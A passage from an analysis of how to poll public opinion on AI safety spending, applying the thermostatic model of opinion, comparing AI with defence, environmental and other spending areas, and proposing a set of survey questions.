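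Pollsters have repeated two questions about money, but neither has enough usable waves to support a model like Wlezien's, and neither compares spending on safety with spending on capability. In 2023, the Ronald Reagan Institute found support for more military spending on technologies such as AI. Its question comes closer to measuring support for capability spending, but it combines AI with other technologies.

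### Five waves or forty

A researcher who uses the thermostatic equation to explain opinion on AI safety spending has to estimate a constant, the effect of threat and the effect of spending. Each estimate uses up one observation, and the remaining observations, called degrees of freedom, are used to estimate how much the unexplained part of opinion varies. Five waves leave two degrees of freedom, and forty leave 37. The critical t value, which is how many standard errors from zero an estimate must be to be statistically significant, is 4.30 with five waves and 2.03 with forty.

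If she worked with changes between waves, as Wlezien did, five waves would give her only four changes. That would leave one degree of freedom and a critical value of 12.7.

The standard errors are also larger in a short series. Suppose each wave interviews a random 1,000 people, of whom 50 percent say "too little" and 20 percent say "too much". The net score of +30 then has a standard error of about 2.47 points. Suppose also that spending has a standard deviation of 10 percent and is unrelated to threat. With five waves, the smallest statistically significant response to a 10 percent rise in spending is 4.30 × 2.47 ÷ √4, or about 5.3 points. With forty waves, it is 2.03 × 2.47 ÷ √39, or 0.8 points.

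Five waves would probably be enough to detect a response as strong as the 27 points Wlezien estimated for defence, but they would usually miss one as weak as the 2 points for social programmes.

Real AI data would make the test harder, because spending and alarming news have both increased since 2022. If their correlation were 0.9, the smallest response that would be statistically significant with five waves would be about 12 points. Opinion also has to vary for the model to explain anything. In Pew's five comparable waves, the share more concerned than excited jumped from 38 to 52 percent between December 2022 and the following summer, then stayed between 50 and 52 percent for three years, so any model of those answers would mostly be explaining a single jump.

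Polling more often would help only a little, since budgets usually change once a year, but polling in more countries would help more. Seven countries with five yearly waves each would give 35 observations. After estimating a constant for each country and the two effects, the researcher would have 26 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.06. Adding countries would help more in estimating the effect of spending than the effect of threat, because people in all seven countries would read about many of the same incidents.

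### Comparisons that may fit better than defence

Public spending on science is a closer comparison for AI research than defence spending is, because the results are uncertain, the benefits come late, and companies do much of the work. YouGov's *Do you think federal funding for scientific research done by private companies* (2025) names companies as the recipients, which the Wisconsin statements on AI don't do. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) describes annual surveys going back more than 30 years, so there is also a long record. Defence is the better comparison on threat, because no rival power or accident regularly changes how much people want to spend on science.

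Polls on science spending could also show whether people respond to research budgets at all. According to NEA News' *Americans Want Scientific Research. The Government Cut It Anyway* (2026), the Trump administration made deep cuts to federally funded research in 2025. Under the thermostatic model, the share of people who want more spending should have risen afterwards. If answers to the same question, asked before and after the cuts, show no rise, people seem unlikely to respond to the much smaller and less visible budget for AI safety.

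Environmental protection is the best match for safety spending because private industry causes much of the harm, governments respond with both rules and money, and the GSS has asked about spending on environmental protection since 1973. Polls have also asked how much people would pay for it. The University of Chicago (2025) reports that 38 percent of Americans would pay a carbon fee of $1 a month, down from 52 percent in 2021. About 30 percent would pay $10 or $20, and about 20 percent $75 or $100.

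Most opponents therefore reject even a $1 fee, and making the fee a hundred times larger cuts support only by about half. On average, people were willing to pay about $30 a month, although most wouldn't pay $1. A poll on AI safety could easily give the same result, and its average would then be a poor guide to what a majority would accept.

The carbon poll also gives the thermostatic model little support. The average amount fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, when the model would predict a rise because the federal government was retreating from climate policy. A fee on energy bills isn't federal spending, though, so this is weak evidence. The environment also differs from AI because people can see smog and dirty rivers but not a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

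Nuclear safety is more like AI safety than defence is in one respect, because the industry that makes the useful product also creates the danger. In the United States, fees from nuclear companies cover most of the regulator's budget, which offers a model for making AI companies pay for outside testing. But the GSS has never asked about spending on nuclear safety, and a power station's product stays the same, while AI systems gain new abilities every few months.

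Pandemic preparedness is the closest match for extinction risk. In both cases, money spent today reduces the chance of a rare disaster, and nobody can easily tell whether it worked. Some research on dangerous viruses also creates part of the risk, much as AI capability research does. But the polling data on preparedness are less useful than those on defence, because the long-running questions cover health in general, and Covid-19 is the only recent pandemic large enough to test how opinion responds.

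### What carries over to AI

Pollsters can reuse the older question formats. The GSS question, which asks whether spending is too much, too little or about right, would work for AI with few changes, and Annenberg already uses the same answer choices for regulation. Pollsters should also test wordings side by side, because "AI safety" could be as loaded as "welfare". Naming a cost will probably lower support, as it did in polling on a carbon fee.

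We can't compare levels of support between polls that use different question formats. Defense News (2024) reported that 79 percent of Americans wanted a larger military budget in the Reagan Institute's 2024 survey. In 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, only 61 percent told the GSS that the country spent too little on defence. The Reagan survey apparently asked whether people supported or opposed an increase, while the GSS also let them answer "about the right amount". That difference is a likelier explanation for the gap than greater alarm in 2024.

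The size of the public's response to spending doesn't carry over to AI either. Anthropic's spending on compute rose by 284 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. In Wlezien's defence equation, growth that large would lower the net score by 767 points, on a scale that runs only from +100 to −100. His estimate of the effect of threat also doesn't apply, because he measured threat by how many people disliked the Soviet Union.

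How quickly people adjust their views to AI spending is also unknown. Opinion on defence mostly responded within a couple of months of a budget decision, but AI companies make spending decisions in private and may never announce them, so researchers don't know what date to measure the response from.

Defence may also be the wrong comparison. Safety research at AI companies is more like space exploration and other programmes that get little news coverage. Wlezien found no reliable public response to changes in spending on those programmes, so for now the best guess is that people won't respond to changes in companies' safety spending either. That could change if Congress voted on a specific sum for AI safety each year and the news covered the vote.

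The comparison is still worth making because it gives testable predictions. If a large, well-publicized increase in safety spending didn't reduce the share who say "too little" is spent, that would count against a thermostatic response. Researchers can check this only if they ask the question before the increase.

### A small set of questions to start now

Six questions would cover the main needs and take a respondent a few minutes:

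| Question | Answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Are AI companies spending too much, too little or about the right amount on making AI systems safe? | Those three, or don't know | Relative preference on safety |
| The same question about making AI systems able to do more | The same | Relative preference on capability |
| In the past year, has AI companies' spending on safety gone up, gone down or stayed the same? | Those three, or don't know | Whether people notice changes |
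| How would you divide $100 among safety, capability and service for existing customers? | Three amounts that add up to $100 | The trade-off |
| Is AI an opportunity or a risk for society? | 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk) | Threat |
| Would you pay an extra $1, $10 or $75 a month in tax for research to make AI systems safe? | Yes, no or don't know, with one price chosen at random | Effect of a named cost |

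The question on opportunity and risk follows the wording that Lundgren and Tallberg used in seven countries, which would make it easier to compare results with other countries. The question about whether spending has changed matters most if companies keep their budgets private. Researchers could use it to test whether people who think safety spending has risen are less likely to ask for more, although people who distrust AI companies may also assume that it hasn't risen.

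A random half of the sample should get the first two questions with "the federal government" in place of "AI companies". Testing different labels for safety every few years would be enough, because the gap in support between spending on "welfare" and spending on "assistance to the poor" lasted for decades.

A probability panel such as Annenberg's could ask these questions twice a year, always in the same two months. With 2,000 people per wave and a design effect like Annenberg's, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points for the whole sample and 4 points for each half. If the pollster had to change the wording or the panel, it should run the old and new versions together for one wave.

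After five years the series would have ten waves, which would leave seven degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.36. Most of the increase in the critical value caused by a short record would then be gone. The researchers would still need yearly figures on how the companies divide their computing power, unless they studied only the changes that people believe have happened.
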